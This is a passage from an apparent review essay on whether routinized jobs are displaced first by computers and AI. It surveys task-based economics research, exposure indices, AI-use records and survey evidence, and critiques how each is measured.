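Between 1970 and 1998, routine information work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Nonroutine analytic work, such as solving mathematical problems, rose by 6.8, and nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. The change was much larger for women, whose routine information work fell by almost 17 points, compared with about 4 for men. Both kinds of routine work had grown during the 1960s, before most industries had computers, so the later decline reversed the earlier trend. Most of the decline took place within industries,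 rather than through the shrinking of industries that employed many clerks.

The most important result for the displacement claim is that the amount of routine work in an industry in 1960 predicted its computer use in 1997. Autor and colleagues found this retrospectively by comparing the share of each industry's work that was routine in 1960 with the share of its workers who used computers in 1997. For each additional percentage point of routine work in 1960, an industry ranked 1.85 places higher in computer use on a scale from 0 to 100. Two industries 10 points apart in 1960 would therefore be about 19 places apart in 1997, or roughly 13 percentage points apart in the share of workers using a computer.

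Routine work therefore predicted where computers would go, but it explained only about 10% of the variation between industries. The test is also less of a forecast than it appears. The mix of occupations in each industry comes from 1960, but the ratings of what people did in those occupations come from the 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, by which time some employers had already brought in computers.

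The tasks within occupations also changed. In 1976 the Labor Department's career handbook said secretaries relieved their employers of routine duties, and mentioned typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared ratings of job tasks from 1977 and 1991 and found that such changes were common. Occupations that adopted computers fastest lost the most routine information work and gained the most nonroutine work. They estimate that changes in tasks could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations.

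Machinists seem to have had a similar experience. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) cites later research on computer-controlled machine tools, which found that machinists spent less time positioning tools and more time programming and correcting the machines. Braverman had expected that work to go to people in an office.

#### What the ratings measured

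The study's measures are its weakest part. Autor and colleagues measured routine information work by how far a job requires workers to adapt to "set limits, tolerances, or standards." A job could score high because its tasks follow rules, or because the employer has imposed strict standards on tasks that don't. The measure therefore captures some employer-imposed standardization along with routine tasks, and no one can separate the two afterward. They measured routine manual work by finger dexterity, which dentists need as well as assemblers.

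They knew the choice might look arbitrary and tried replacing each rating with a combination of four. Most of the results held up. But the link between computers and the decline of routine information work, which is the most relevant to office jobs, was then statistically significant only in the 1990s.

### Scoring an occupation

Later researchers needed a single number for how routine an occupation is. The best known is the routine task intensity index, or RTI, which David Autor and David Dorn used in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013):

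RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

"Manual" here means nonroutine physical work, "abstract" means nonroutine thinking and managing, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here is the calculation for two made-up occupations with scores out of 10.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-entry clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.39 |
| School caretaker | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.69 − 1.61 − 0.69 = −1.61 |

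The clerk's job scores as highly routine and the caretaker's as the opposite, which seems right. But the index has some odd properties. If the clerk's manual score falls from 1 to 0.5, the RTI rises from 1.39 to 2.08 although the paperwork hasn't changed, so a desk job can look more routine just because it involves little manual work. Doubling all three scores lowers the index by 0.69, because the formula subtracts two logarithms and adds only one.

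The more serious problem for the displacement claim is that the RTI formula omits discretion. If an insurer stops letting its clerks make exceptions, their jobs become more routinized but their RTI stays the same.

### The shrinking middle

Autor and Dorn used the index to compare 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, which together cover the mainland United States. They counted an occupation as routine if it was in the top third by RTI in 1980. In zones where a large share of workers held routine jobs that year, employers took up computers faster, and workers without a college education moved more into service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and home care. A zone's jobs in 1980 might already have reflected some other local trend, so Autor and Dorn also predicted each zone's routine share from its mix of industries in 1950, and got similar results.

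Nationally, the share of working hours in service occupations grew by 30% between 1980 and 2005, after three decades of being flat or falling. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization.

Europe followed the same pattern. *Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) studied 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010 and ranked 21 groups of occupations by pay. The share of total hours worked fell by 9.3 percentage points in the nine middle groups, and rose by 5.6 points in the eight best-paid groups and 3.7 points in the four worst-paid. Their model, which combines routine tasks with offshoring, could explain much of this shift, both within and between industries. In an earlier version, *Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), they found that routine tasks mattered most, offshoring played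 some part, and changes in how countries set wages explained little.

The effect of offshoring on routine jobs is hard to separate from that of automation. Once an employer has written down how to process an invoice, a clerk in another country can follow the instructions, and so can a computer. The same telephone and data networks that spread office software also made it cheaper to send work abroad. A routine occupation that shrank in the 1990s may therefore have lost jobs to workers abroad rather than to computers.

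Polarization fits the theory of routine tasks well and Braverman's theory less well. Fast-food kitchens run on timers, fixed portions and scripts for taking orders, so they are about as routinized as workplaces get. But food preparation belongs to the group of service occupations that grew, because computers could not assemble a hamburger cheaply, even when managers closely prescribed the steps. Employment shrank in the middle of the pay scale, in jobs such as clerical work and machine operation, where computers suited the tasks and wages were high enough to make replacing workers worthwhile.

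### The 47% forecast

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They thought computers were becoming able to do nonroutine tasks as well as routine ones, so they looked for what might still prevent automation.

Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and, with help from other machine-learning researchers, labeled each one as automatable or not. They then described every occupation with nine O*NET ratings covering three supposed barriers to automation: working with one's hands in awkward places, creativity, and dealing with people. An algorithm called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the labels related to the ratings and gave each of the study's 702 occupations a probability of being automatable,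 based on how closely it resembled the labeled ones. They counted any occupation above 70% as high risk.

Experts judged only a tenth of the 702 occupations, and the algorithm extended their opinions to the rest. People often take all 702 scores for expert judgments, and Gupta and Kumar describe them that way.

The American Action Forum, a US think tank, objected to how Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations they labeled. Frey and Osborne had written that picking occupations they were confident about reduced the risk of bias. In *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, the think tank replied that this only selects the jobs on which everyone agrees, and people who agree can all be wrong in the same direction. It also found cases where the algorithm contradicted the labels. The algorithm gave restaurant servers a 94% chance of automation and managers of transportation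 and storage a 59% chance, though Frey and Osborne had labeled both occupations as safe.

A contradiction like this may not be a mistake, since the algorithm was meant partly to smooth out inconsistent labels. But nine ratings can miss a lot about a job, as they do for waiters. Waiting tables requires little originality by O*NET's standards and rarely involves working in a cramped space, but the ratings can't reflect that many customers like having a person bring their dinner.

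A more influential objection came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who repeated the exercise in 2016 with a survey in which individual workers reported what they did. They found that only about 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries were highly automatable. Gupta and Kumar give a range of 9% to 14% for estimates of this kind. These estimates are much lower because people with the same job title do different things. Many bookkeepers also deal with clients, for instance, so their jobs are rated harder to automate than the occupation's average suggests.

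This partly supports the displacement claim by confirming that differences between employers are large enough to change a forecast completely. But none of these studies measured whether an employer had routinized a job. *The Future of Employment* also left out jobs that technology might create, so even perfect scores would not predict total employment.

### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." This makes automation difficult because a programmer can't write down rules that nobody can state, even for tasks people find easy. Economists now call this problem Polanyi's paradox.

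Autor and colleagues relied on this in 2003. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a check. In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns, but said these had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Speech recognition could then handle words and short phrases but only the simplest conversation.

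Ten years later, *The Future of Employment* quoted the same two examples and reported that computers could already do much of both. To build a handwriting reader, engineers collect thousands of samples, have people label them with the right letters, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels, so no one has to explain what makes an "a" an "a." They then test it on samples it hasn't seen. Translation worked similarly. The United Nations has people translate its documents into six languages, so Google could judge its software by how closely it reproduced those translations.

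Learning from examples gets around Polanyi's paradox, but unlike writing rules, it requires examples of the work and someone who can tell good results from bad ones. Frey and Osborne wrote that computers do relatively well when "the criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated." Whether results can be checked then matters more than whether anyone can write the rules. Employers need fewer examples with large language models, because developers have already trained the models on an enormous amount of text. An employer who wants one to answer letters may need only a few good letters and a way to check the answers.

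AI that learns from examples instead of written rules changes which jobs look vulnerable. Nobody has written complete rules for translating a novel or finding the fault in a computer program, but translators and programmers leave behind huge amounts of finished work to learn from, and programmers can run tests to check whether a fix worked. A hotel cleaner may have a printed checklist and 25 minutes per room. That job is thoroughly routinized, but there is no record of how the cleaner's hands move, which a robot would need.

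Routinization still helps prepare a job for AI where it produces data. A call center that has recorded and scored every call for ten years has a large collection of graded examples, while a small law office where the partners settle things over lunch has almost none. Managing by metrics may therefore prepare a job for AI more than scripting the work does.

The numbers managers already have may measure the wrong thing. A call center can record the length of a call at almost no cost, but finding out whether the customer's internet works costs far more. If managers judge an AI system by the numbers they have, it may look easy to verify even though nobody is checking what matters. Verifiability could then speed up the replacement of workers without helping the people who are supposed to catch mistakes.

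### An employer's decision

In the model that Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, uses, a machine takes over a task when it costs less than the wage. This is a good start, but it ignores the cost of setting the machine up and of checking what it does. A slightly fuller rule is to automate if:

F < N(w − c − v)

F is the fixed cost of setting up the system, including connecting it to the company's records and working out what it should do. N is the number of hours of similar work the system would replace over its useful life. w is the hourly wage, c is the machine's cost for the same hour of work, and v is the cost of checking that hour's output.

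Routinization affects almost every term. Written procedures lower the setup cost F, and fixed standards lower the cost v of checking the output. If a company makes fifty branches handle invoices the same way, one system can serve all of them, which raises N. All three changes favor automation. But routinization also lowers the wage w, because employers can pay for only the skill that each part of the work requires (the Babbage principle), and a lower wage reduces the savings from automation.

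Suppose the machine costs $10 an hour and nobody checks it, so v is zero. It saves $30 an hour if it replaces someone who earns $40, but only $5 if it replaces someone who earns $15. The next table adds a setup cost of $300,000 and shows what happens if the machine becomes cheaper.

| | Worker earns $40 | Worker earns $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per hour if the machine costs $10 | $30 | $5 |
| Hours needed to recover $300,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
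| Saving per hour if the machine costs $2 | $38 | $13 |
| Hours needed to recover $300,000 | about 7,900 | about 23,100 |

At 2,000 hours a year, 10,000 hours is five years of one person's work and 60,000 hours is thirty. At a machine cost of $10, the routinized job would be equally attractive to automate only if its setup cost fell from $300,000 to $50,000 or the company had six times as many hours of similar work. Either could happen, since a big call center has plenty of hours and a good script may save months of setup. But the theory alone doesn't determine whether routinization makes automation more or less likely.

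Judging by the last two rows, this may depend on the date. When the machine's cost falls from $10 to $2, the saving on the $40 worker rises by about a quarter, while the saving on the $15 worker more than doubles. AI should therefore go first to well-paid work, while it is expensive, and spread to badly paid work later, as it gets cheaper. If so, studies from different years could correctly find opposite effects of routinization.

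Comparing jobs with equal wages is the right way to test Braverman's mechanism, but it leaves out the effect of lower pay. A forecast of which jobs will disappear first should include that effect, because employers will consider it.

The rule leaves out many costs, including severance pay, strikes, lawsuits and errors that nobody catches. It also covers only whether a machine is worth buying, not when to buy it. An employer who expects a better and cheaper system next year may sensibly wait, even if today's system would be profitable.

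#### What is left for checking

The same arithmetic limits oversight. If the machine costs $10 an hour and replaces a worker who earns $15, the employer can spend at most $5 checking each hour's worth of work before the saving is gone. That buys 15 minutes from a reviewer who earns $20 an hour. If the machine replaces a $40 worker, the employer can spend up to $30, which buys 45 minutes from a reviewer who also earns $40. The setup cost has to come out of the same money, so the real limits are lower.

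Low wages therefore give employers a reason to cut checking, since automating a badly paid job may save money only if people barely look at the results. This would support the claim that oversight weakens first in routinized work, but for a reason unrelated to workers' habits of obedience. However, routinized output may take less time to check, and 15 minutes could be enough to review an hour's worth of standard address changes. Only studies of actual reviewers can show which effect is larger.

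### New tasks and people who can't move

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, two economists who developed the task model further, add that technology creates tasks as well as taking them away from people, and that people often do the new tasks first. They call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the arrival of new tasks for people reinstatement. As Gupta and Kumar summarize the theory, workers' share of income depends on the share of all tasks that people perform.

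If people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks and machines take over 10 of those, people's share falls from 60% to 50%. If 15 new tasks then appear and people do all of them, they have 65 tasks out of 115, or about 57%. Workers have regained most of their lost share, although they do not get the 10 old tasks back.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that displacement by automation and the creation of new tasks roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, with the first lowering the demand for labor by about 0.5% a year and the second raising it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and new tasks offset only half of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warned about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. These harm workers most because the product hardly gets cheaper, so customers don't buy much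 more of it and the employer has little reason to hire. A machine that saves $5 on a $15 worker is closer to this than one that saves $30 on a $40 worker. Employers may therefore be less tempted to automate routinized jobs, but doing so may leave workers worse off than automating other jobs would.

New tasks are much harder to forecast than lost ones. Gupta and Kumar list seventeen emerging kinds of work, mostly in supervising, governing or working alongside AI. In a 2025 review of the field, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that had systematically tried to predict new occupations. Forecasters of net job loss therefore tend to count losses more carefully than gains.

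New tasks also help only those who can do them. The clerk could move from forms to complaints because computers couldn't handle complaints. Fan argues that AI, like earlier automation, tends to affect occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily switch to are often affected too. Fan estimates that workers recover only around 20% of their lost wages by changing occupations. The estimate uses the chatbot model GPT-4o to assess which tasks AI could do, and it relies on how workers responded to earlier automation, so it could be quite wrong for AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and the 2003 model doesn't include it.

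#### Expert and inexpert tasks

In the computer era, employment fell in occupations that did a lot of routine work, but pay often rose. The older theory doesn't easily explain this, because if computers replaced routine work, both should have fallen. David Autor and Neil Thompson offer an explanation in *Expertise* (2025). Freund and Mann describe its model as a strict hierarchy in which experts can do the work of less expert people, but not the reverse.

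In this model, automation's effect on employment and pay depends on which part of a job it removes. If software adds up the columns and leaves a bookkeeper with the disputed accounts, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises. If a navigation app finds the route for a taxi driver, the hardest part of the job is gone. More people can drive a taxi, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of US data. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did much routine work in 1980, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

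The RTI index can't distinguish between these two occupations, because it measures how routine the work is but not how much expertise the routine part required. Falling pay is also a poor sign of displacement, because in this model pay falls in exactly the occupations where employment grows.

Freund and Mann apply a related idea to language models, though without a hierarchy of expertise. They used a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their time among 38 kinds of task, and found that workers spend more than half their time on a single kind in only 2% of occupations. When AI takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others, so a lawyer who was especially good at processing documents loses and a colleague who is better with clients gains. In their projections, office workers who excelled at handling information tend to leave for other occupations and take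 large pay cuts, while those who are good at dealing with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people whom the paperwork had kept out of these jobs. The projections hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they show who would gain or lose within a job but not how many jobs there would be.

If having other tasks protects workers, routinization may endanger them for a reason the employer's rule leaves out. A claims handler who investigates, negotiates and fills in forms can spend more time investigating and negotiating when AI fills in the forms. But an employer who has divided the work may already have given the investigating and negotiating to someone else, leaving a clerk who only fills in forms. When AI takes over that task, the clerk has nothing else to do, even if the employer saves little on the wage.

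## Ratings of tasks and records of AI use

Some rankings of jobs that AI can do put clerks near the top, as we would expect if employers have divided work so finely that those clerks only fill in forms. Other rankings put programmers and analysts at the top, though they mostly plan their own work. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions: how much time AI would save on a task, whether it could learn the task through practice, or whether anyone has actually handed the task over.

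### Scores based on time saved

Many later studies use scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced, mainly at OpenAI, for *GPTs are GPTs*. Human annotators and GPT-4 read task descriptions from O*NET and judged whether a language model would at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. They rated a task E0 if a model would not save that much time, E1 if a chatbot alone would, E2 if the saving depends on extra software built around the model, and E3 if it depends on the model handling images. The usual score, which *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) also adopts, counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 or E3 task as 0.5, and an E0 task as 0.

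Take an office job with ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone would halve the time for two of them, and a chatbot with extra software would do so for another four. The job's score is:

(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4

No data can determine how much credit a task should get for software that nobody has built yet, but the choice greatly changes the results. Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 and found 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

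Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. Scores were generally higher in better-paid occupations and in those that rely on writing or programming. They were lower in occupations that rely on science and critical thinking, and in those with a lot of routine manual work.

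Higher-paid jobs tend to be more exposed to AI because language models produce text and code, and people who write or program for a living tend to earn more than manual workers. A machine operator's work may be far more repetitive than a lawyer's, but a language model can't load a press. The European Commission's *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different method, linking 352 tests of AI to the mental abilities that occupations require. Exposure rose in every occupational group between 2008 and 2024, and was higher in high-skilled jobs than in elementary ones.

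Asking about time saved also leaves out how the employer organizes the job. A claims clerk who completes a fixed letter template and a lawyer who writes each letter from scratch might both finish in half the time, and both tasks would get the same rating. Eloundou and colleagues also deliberately did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. High scores for lawyers or clerks are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that AI replaces people in routinized work first.

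### Tasks that AI could learn by practice

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, instead rate tasks by whether developers could train AI to do them through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from reinforcement learning, so their index may be a better guide to the next few years than a judgment of what chatbots could do in 2023.

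Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 17,951 O*NET tasks. It first classified each task by whether it requires a physical body. Tasks it classified as requiring one, 40.7% of the total, scored zero. It then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 4.5 |
| Simulability | Developers can cheaply copy the setting in software | 5.4 |
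| Observability | The necessary information is digital and well organized | 5.5 |
| Task variability | One case looks much like the next | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 4.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 4.6 |
| Tool access | AI can work through text or code, without clicking through screens | 6.1 |
| Tangible output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade on its own | 6.4 |

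The task's score puts the average of these eight numbers on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

A task rated 7 on every dimension scores about 67. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. Physical tasks pull this average down sharply. For example, a job whose three equally important tasks score 70, 60 and 0 gets a score of 43.

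Data entry keyers come first, at 71.0, and the rest of the top ten are also clerical jobs. This looks like good news for the displacement claim. But the average for all office and administrative occupations is 49.2, and for computer and mathematical occupations it is 47.1, so the index hardly separates clerks from programmers as groups. (Construction averages 8.2.)

The clerical result is also partly built into the index. A task scores higher if its cases are alike and its chains of decisions are short, which is close to what people mean by routine. The instructions also require Gemini to take the occupation into account. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's example, writing letters scores differently for a legal secretary, whose letters follow templates, than for a chief executive. But Gemini received only the job title and the task, so its score rests on an assumption about how much freedom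 a legal secretary has.

The index also does not identify which dimension matters, because tasks that score high on one tend to score high on the others. A single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation. Verifiability and sameness therefore mostly rise together, but testing the displacement claim against its rivals requires separating them.

#### Jobs that watch and control machines

Eloundou's scores are low for people who monitor equipment or direct traffic, such as gas plant operators, railroad conductors and yardmasters, because they write little. But instruments record what happens in these jobs, the choices are limited, and the results of a decision appear quickly, all of which helps in training AI to do the work. The argument about rule-bound work therefore also applies outside the office, to jobs that consist largely of watching over a system and intervening when something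 goes wrong.

Companies may be unwilling to use AI in a control room even if they can train it for the job. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) presents an index that scores work activities on both how well AI could do them and the consequences if it fails. An activity whose failure could injure or kill someone scores zero however well AI could do it, and one that could lead to serious lawsuits can score no more than 0.3 out of 1. Data scientists, whose work is hardly routine, score about 0.70. Small open models produced the underlying ratings, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the risk of failure is still a serious objection to predicting from ease of training alone whether AI will replace plant operators.

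#### A weak sign in job openings

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared job openings in 867 occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Openings in an occupation fell by 2.9% relative to those in an occupation one standard deviation lower on their index. They compared occupations within the same broad group, so the result doesn't simply reflect an overall slump in office work.

The p-value is 0.085, so if the index had no relation to openings, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve. The standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 6% to a rise of less than 0.5%. Openings in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations followed similar paths until late 2024, then began to diverge, which fits the later spread of reinforcement learning. This hint is worth following up, but a fall in openings does not necessarily mean a fall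 in employment.

The index and Eloundou's scores have a correlation of 0.88 across all tasks, but this fell to 0.15 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the physical tasks. The two methods agree that AI can't do physical work, but they agree little about desk work, where the claim about displacement needs to be tested.

### Agent instructions on GitHub

A task can have a high rating even if no one has ever used AI for it. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to find people who had gone beyond trying AI. People who work with AI agents often write "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a recurring task, such as turning sales figures into a weekly report. Writing a skill file takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question.

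Lee, Cheon and Kim began with about 3.8 million files and kept 887,568 after removing those that were unusable, very short, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work. They used software to convert each file's description and each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each description was to each task. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the files, with more weight on important tasks.

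This produces a very different top ten from the reinforcement learning index, with no occupation in common.

| Rank | Easiest to train by reinforcement learning | Most similar to published agent files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data entry keyers (71.0) | Computer programmers (0.191) |
| 2 | Correspondence clerks (68.6) | Software testers and quality analysts (0.187) |
| 3 | Proofreaders and copy markers (68.6) | Management analysts (0.185) |
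| 4 | Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks (66.6) | Software developers (0.175) |
| 5 | Payroll and timekeeping clerks (66.0) | Computer user support specialists (0.175) |
| 6 | Statistical assistants (65.3) | Technical writers (0.172) |
| 7 | Brokerage clerks (64.6) | Industrial production managers (0.171) |
| 8 | Order clerks (64.2) | Computer and information systems managers (0.171) |
| 9 | Insurance claims and policy clerks (63.1) | Database administrators (0.170) |
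| 10 | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks (62.3) | Web developers (0.169) |

#### What an overlap of 0.33 means

Lee and colleagues then compared their high-scoring occupations with those that Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk in 2013. Frey and Osborne had based their ratings on expert judgments of 70 occupations, which they extended to the rest. The Jaccard coefficient for the two groups, which is the number of occupations in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical groups). Lee and colleagues concluded that delegation to agents is concentrated in sharply different occupations from those rated as high risk in the earlier forecast.

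A third sounds low, but it depends on what chance would produce. Suppose each group contains half of their 748 occupations, or 374. If someone had chosen both groups by drawing names from a hat, they would share about half their members, or 187. The number in at least one group would be 374 + 374 − 187 = 561, and the coefficient would be:

187 / 561 = 0.33

The observed overlap is almost exactly what chance would give, so an occupation's presence on the old high-risk list does not predict whether it scores high on the new index. The old list failed as a forecast, but this does not mean that delegation goes to the opposite kind of job. If it did, the coefficient would be close to zero.

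This calculation assumes that each group holds half of the occupations. Lee and colleagues split their own index at its median, but their article gives no cutoff for Frey and Osborne's scores. The exact cutoff matters little, because chance would give 0.29 if the high-risk group held 40% of occupations and 0.38 if it held 60%.

The old list is also a poor proxy for routinized work because it mixes desk jobs with physical ones. Among the jobs it rated high risk in 2013, tire builders and drywall tapers score near the bottom of the new index, while technical writers and statistical assistants score near the top. If agents are being used only in the desk jobs on the old list, including the physical jobs could hide that pattern. Comparing only desk jobs would be a fairer test.

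#### Whose work the files describe

Average similarity can miss AI use in small groups of workers. If accountants published 1,000 excellent skill files for payroll, each with a similarity of 0.8 to a payroll task instead of 0.1, the task's average across 887,568 files would rise by less than 0.001. Scores for occupations range from 0.041 to 0.191. The index mainly measures how much a job resembles the bulk of what people publish, so a job can score low even if agents already do most of it.

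Much of what people publish on GitHub relates to software. Programmers already have accounts there, know how to write instructions for a machine, and are used to giving code away. An insurance company that has an agent process claims has good reason to keep the instructions private, since they describe its procedures and perhaps its customers' data. The clerks who used to process the claims probably didn't help write the instructions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data overrepresent technically skilled early adopters. They got similar results from about 53,000 files on a marketplace run by Manus, an AI agent company, but the people who publish there are presumably early adopters too.

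This bias matters more for routinized jobs than for most. A programmer with discretion can decide to delegate part of the job and may publish the instructions, whereas in a call center managers make that decision and a supplier may do the work. The files could therefore miss the delegation that the displacement claim is about.

The index rises with wages among occupations that normally require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as wages rise among those that require a master's degree or more, even after Lee and colleagues account for the time-saving scores. They suggest that the most highly trained professionals may rely on tacit knowledge that they can't put into instructions, or that they may be able to write the instructions but prefer not to, because they have the freedom to protect their work.

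Some of the apparent reluctance at the top may reflect the difficulty of using text output to do manual work. Five of the twenty lowest-scoring occupations are surgeons, dentists and other specialists with advanced degrees who work with their hands, and oral surgeons score lowest of all.

### Records of conversations with Claude

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on how people use its chatbot, Claude. The company's researchers match conversations to O*NET tasks and sort the conversations by how the person works with Claude. They count a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little further involvement, or mostly passes back error messages until the result works. They count it as augmentation if the person develops the result with Claude, asks Claude to explain something, or has Claude check their own work.

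Mouchel and colleagues set out how Anthropic turns these records into a score for each task:

- A task with fewer than 100 recorded uses scores zero.
- A task that Eloundou's method rates below 0.5 also scores zero, however often people use Claude for it.
- Any other task scores between 0.5 and 1, and the score is higher if more of the use is automation.

A task that people mostly discuss with Claude can therefore count for about half as much as one they hand over entirely. This weighting is a sensible attempt to bring the measure closer to displacement. But the score is not an independent test of Eloundou's ratings, because of the rule about them. If a task was wrongly rated as unexposed in 2023, no amount of use can correct the mistake. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched have a score above zero, so most occupations appear almost unaffected.

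The distinction between automation and augmentation also covers only what happens in the conversation. If a bookkeeper has Claude produce a complete table and then spends an hour checking it against receipts, the conversation counts as automation, even though a person is firmly in control. These records can help identify where people delegate work to AI, but they can't show whether oversight has weakened.

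The people sorting the conversations also usually don't know what the user does for a living. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A paralegal who asks for help with a contract is preparing a legal document, but the conversation looks like editing. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in chat records from three companies, compared with 22% in workers' own reports. Chat records can therefore make AI use look more concentrated in a few occupations than it is.

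### What workers report

Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, asking for their occupations rather than guessing them. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to O*NET, and marked which ones they do and which they regularly use AI for.

The results fit poorly with a simple version of the displacement claim. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the exposure scores would predict, while people in jobs with a lot of autonomy often use it more. Equitable Growth's column about the survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% use it, compared with a predicted 61%. The figure is 87.3% for computer and information research scientists and around 80% for chief executives.

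Some of the clerical shortfall has little to do with routine. Medical secretaries handle private records, and their mistakes can be serious. Bick and colleagues also suggest that some clerical workers have modest technical skills. But autonomy probably has its own effect, because people who decide how to do their work are free to try a chatbot. A worker who has to follow a script on a locked-down computer can't, even if AI would be good at the job.

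The column reports that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers in the survey use AI, about twice the predicted rate. A sample of 14,000 people from the whole economy can't contain many laundry workers, so this gap may not need an explanation, though the column may be right that even manual jobs involve planning and communication.

Low AI use among clerks is weaker evidence against displacement than it appears. If a clinic installs an AI system to answer the phone, its receptionists don't need to use AI at all. Those who keep their jobs can truthfully report that they never use it, and those who lose them no longer appear in the survey as receptionists. Displacement depends on how employers use AI, but the survey measures how workers use it, and the two can differ greatly in jobs with little discretion.

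The best exposure scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, and the worst explain 5%. Use also varies a great deal within occupations. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI, and the share never exceeds 70%. Age, sex and education explain little of this variation. Experience with AI explains more, as people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. An occupation's current rate of use may therefore reflect how many of its members happened to start early.

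### How much depends on the rater

Most of the recent exposure scores come from asking a language model, so they depend partly on which model is used. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from three companies the same instructions and the same 1,100 items, each pairing one of 44 work tasks with one of 25 groups of British occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important each task was to the workers in a national survey.

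The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. A government planning retraining could therefore conclude that almost no workers need it or that more than a third do.

The models' rankings of jobs by exposure agreed much more closely, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. All nine ranked professional and managerial jobs well above manual and elementary ones. A claim about which jobs are affected first depends only on the order, so the models' disagreement weakens it less than a claim about how many jobs are at risk.

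But even moderate disagreement about the order can change a conclusion. When Henseke and colleagues related exposure to new job adverts, all nine sets of scores at first showed a relative decline in exposed occupations after 2022. Many exposed jobs can also be done from home, and once they adjusted for this, seven sets showed a relative rise and two showed a slight fall. A researcher who had used only one model could have published either result without knowing that other models gave a different one.

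Using models from different companies is not enough to avoid this. Different versions of Google's models disagreed with each other about as much as models from different companies did. If all the models were trained on the same public discussion about which jobs AI threatens, they may share a mistake that averaging their ratings won't remove. The British ratings correlate about equally well with the human and GPT-4 versions of Eloundou's scores, at about 0.76 and 0.75. This is slightly reassuring, but human raters are exposed to the same public discussion and could share the mistake.

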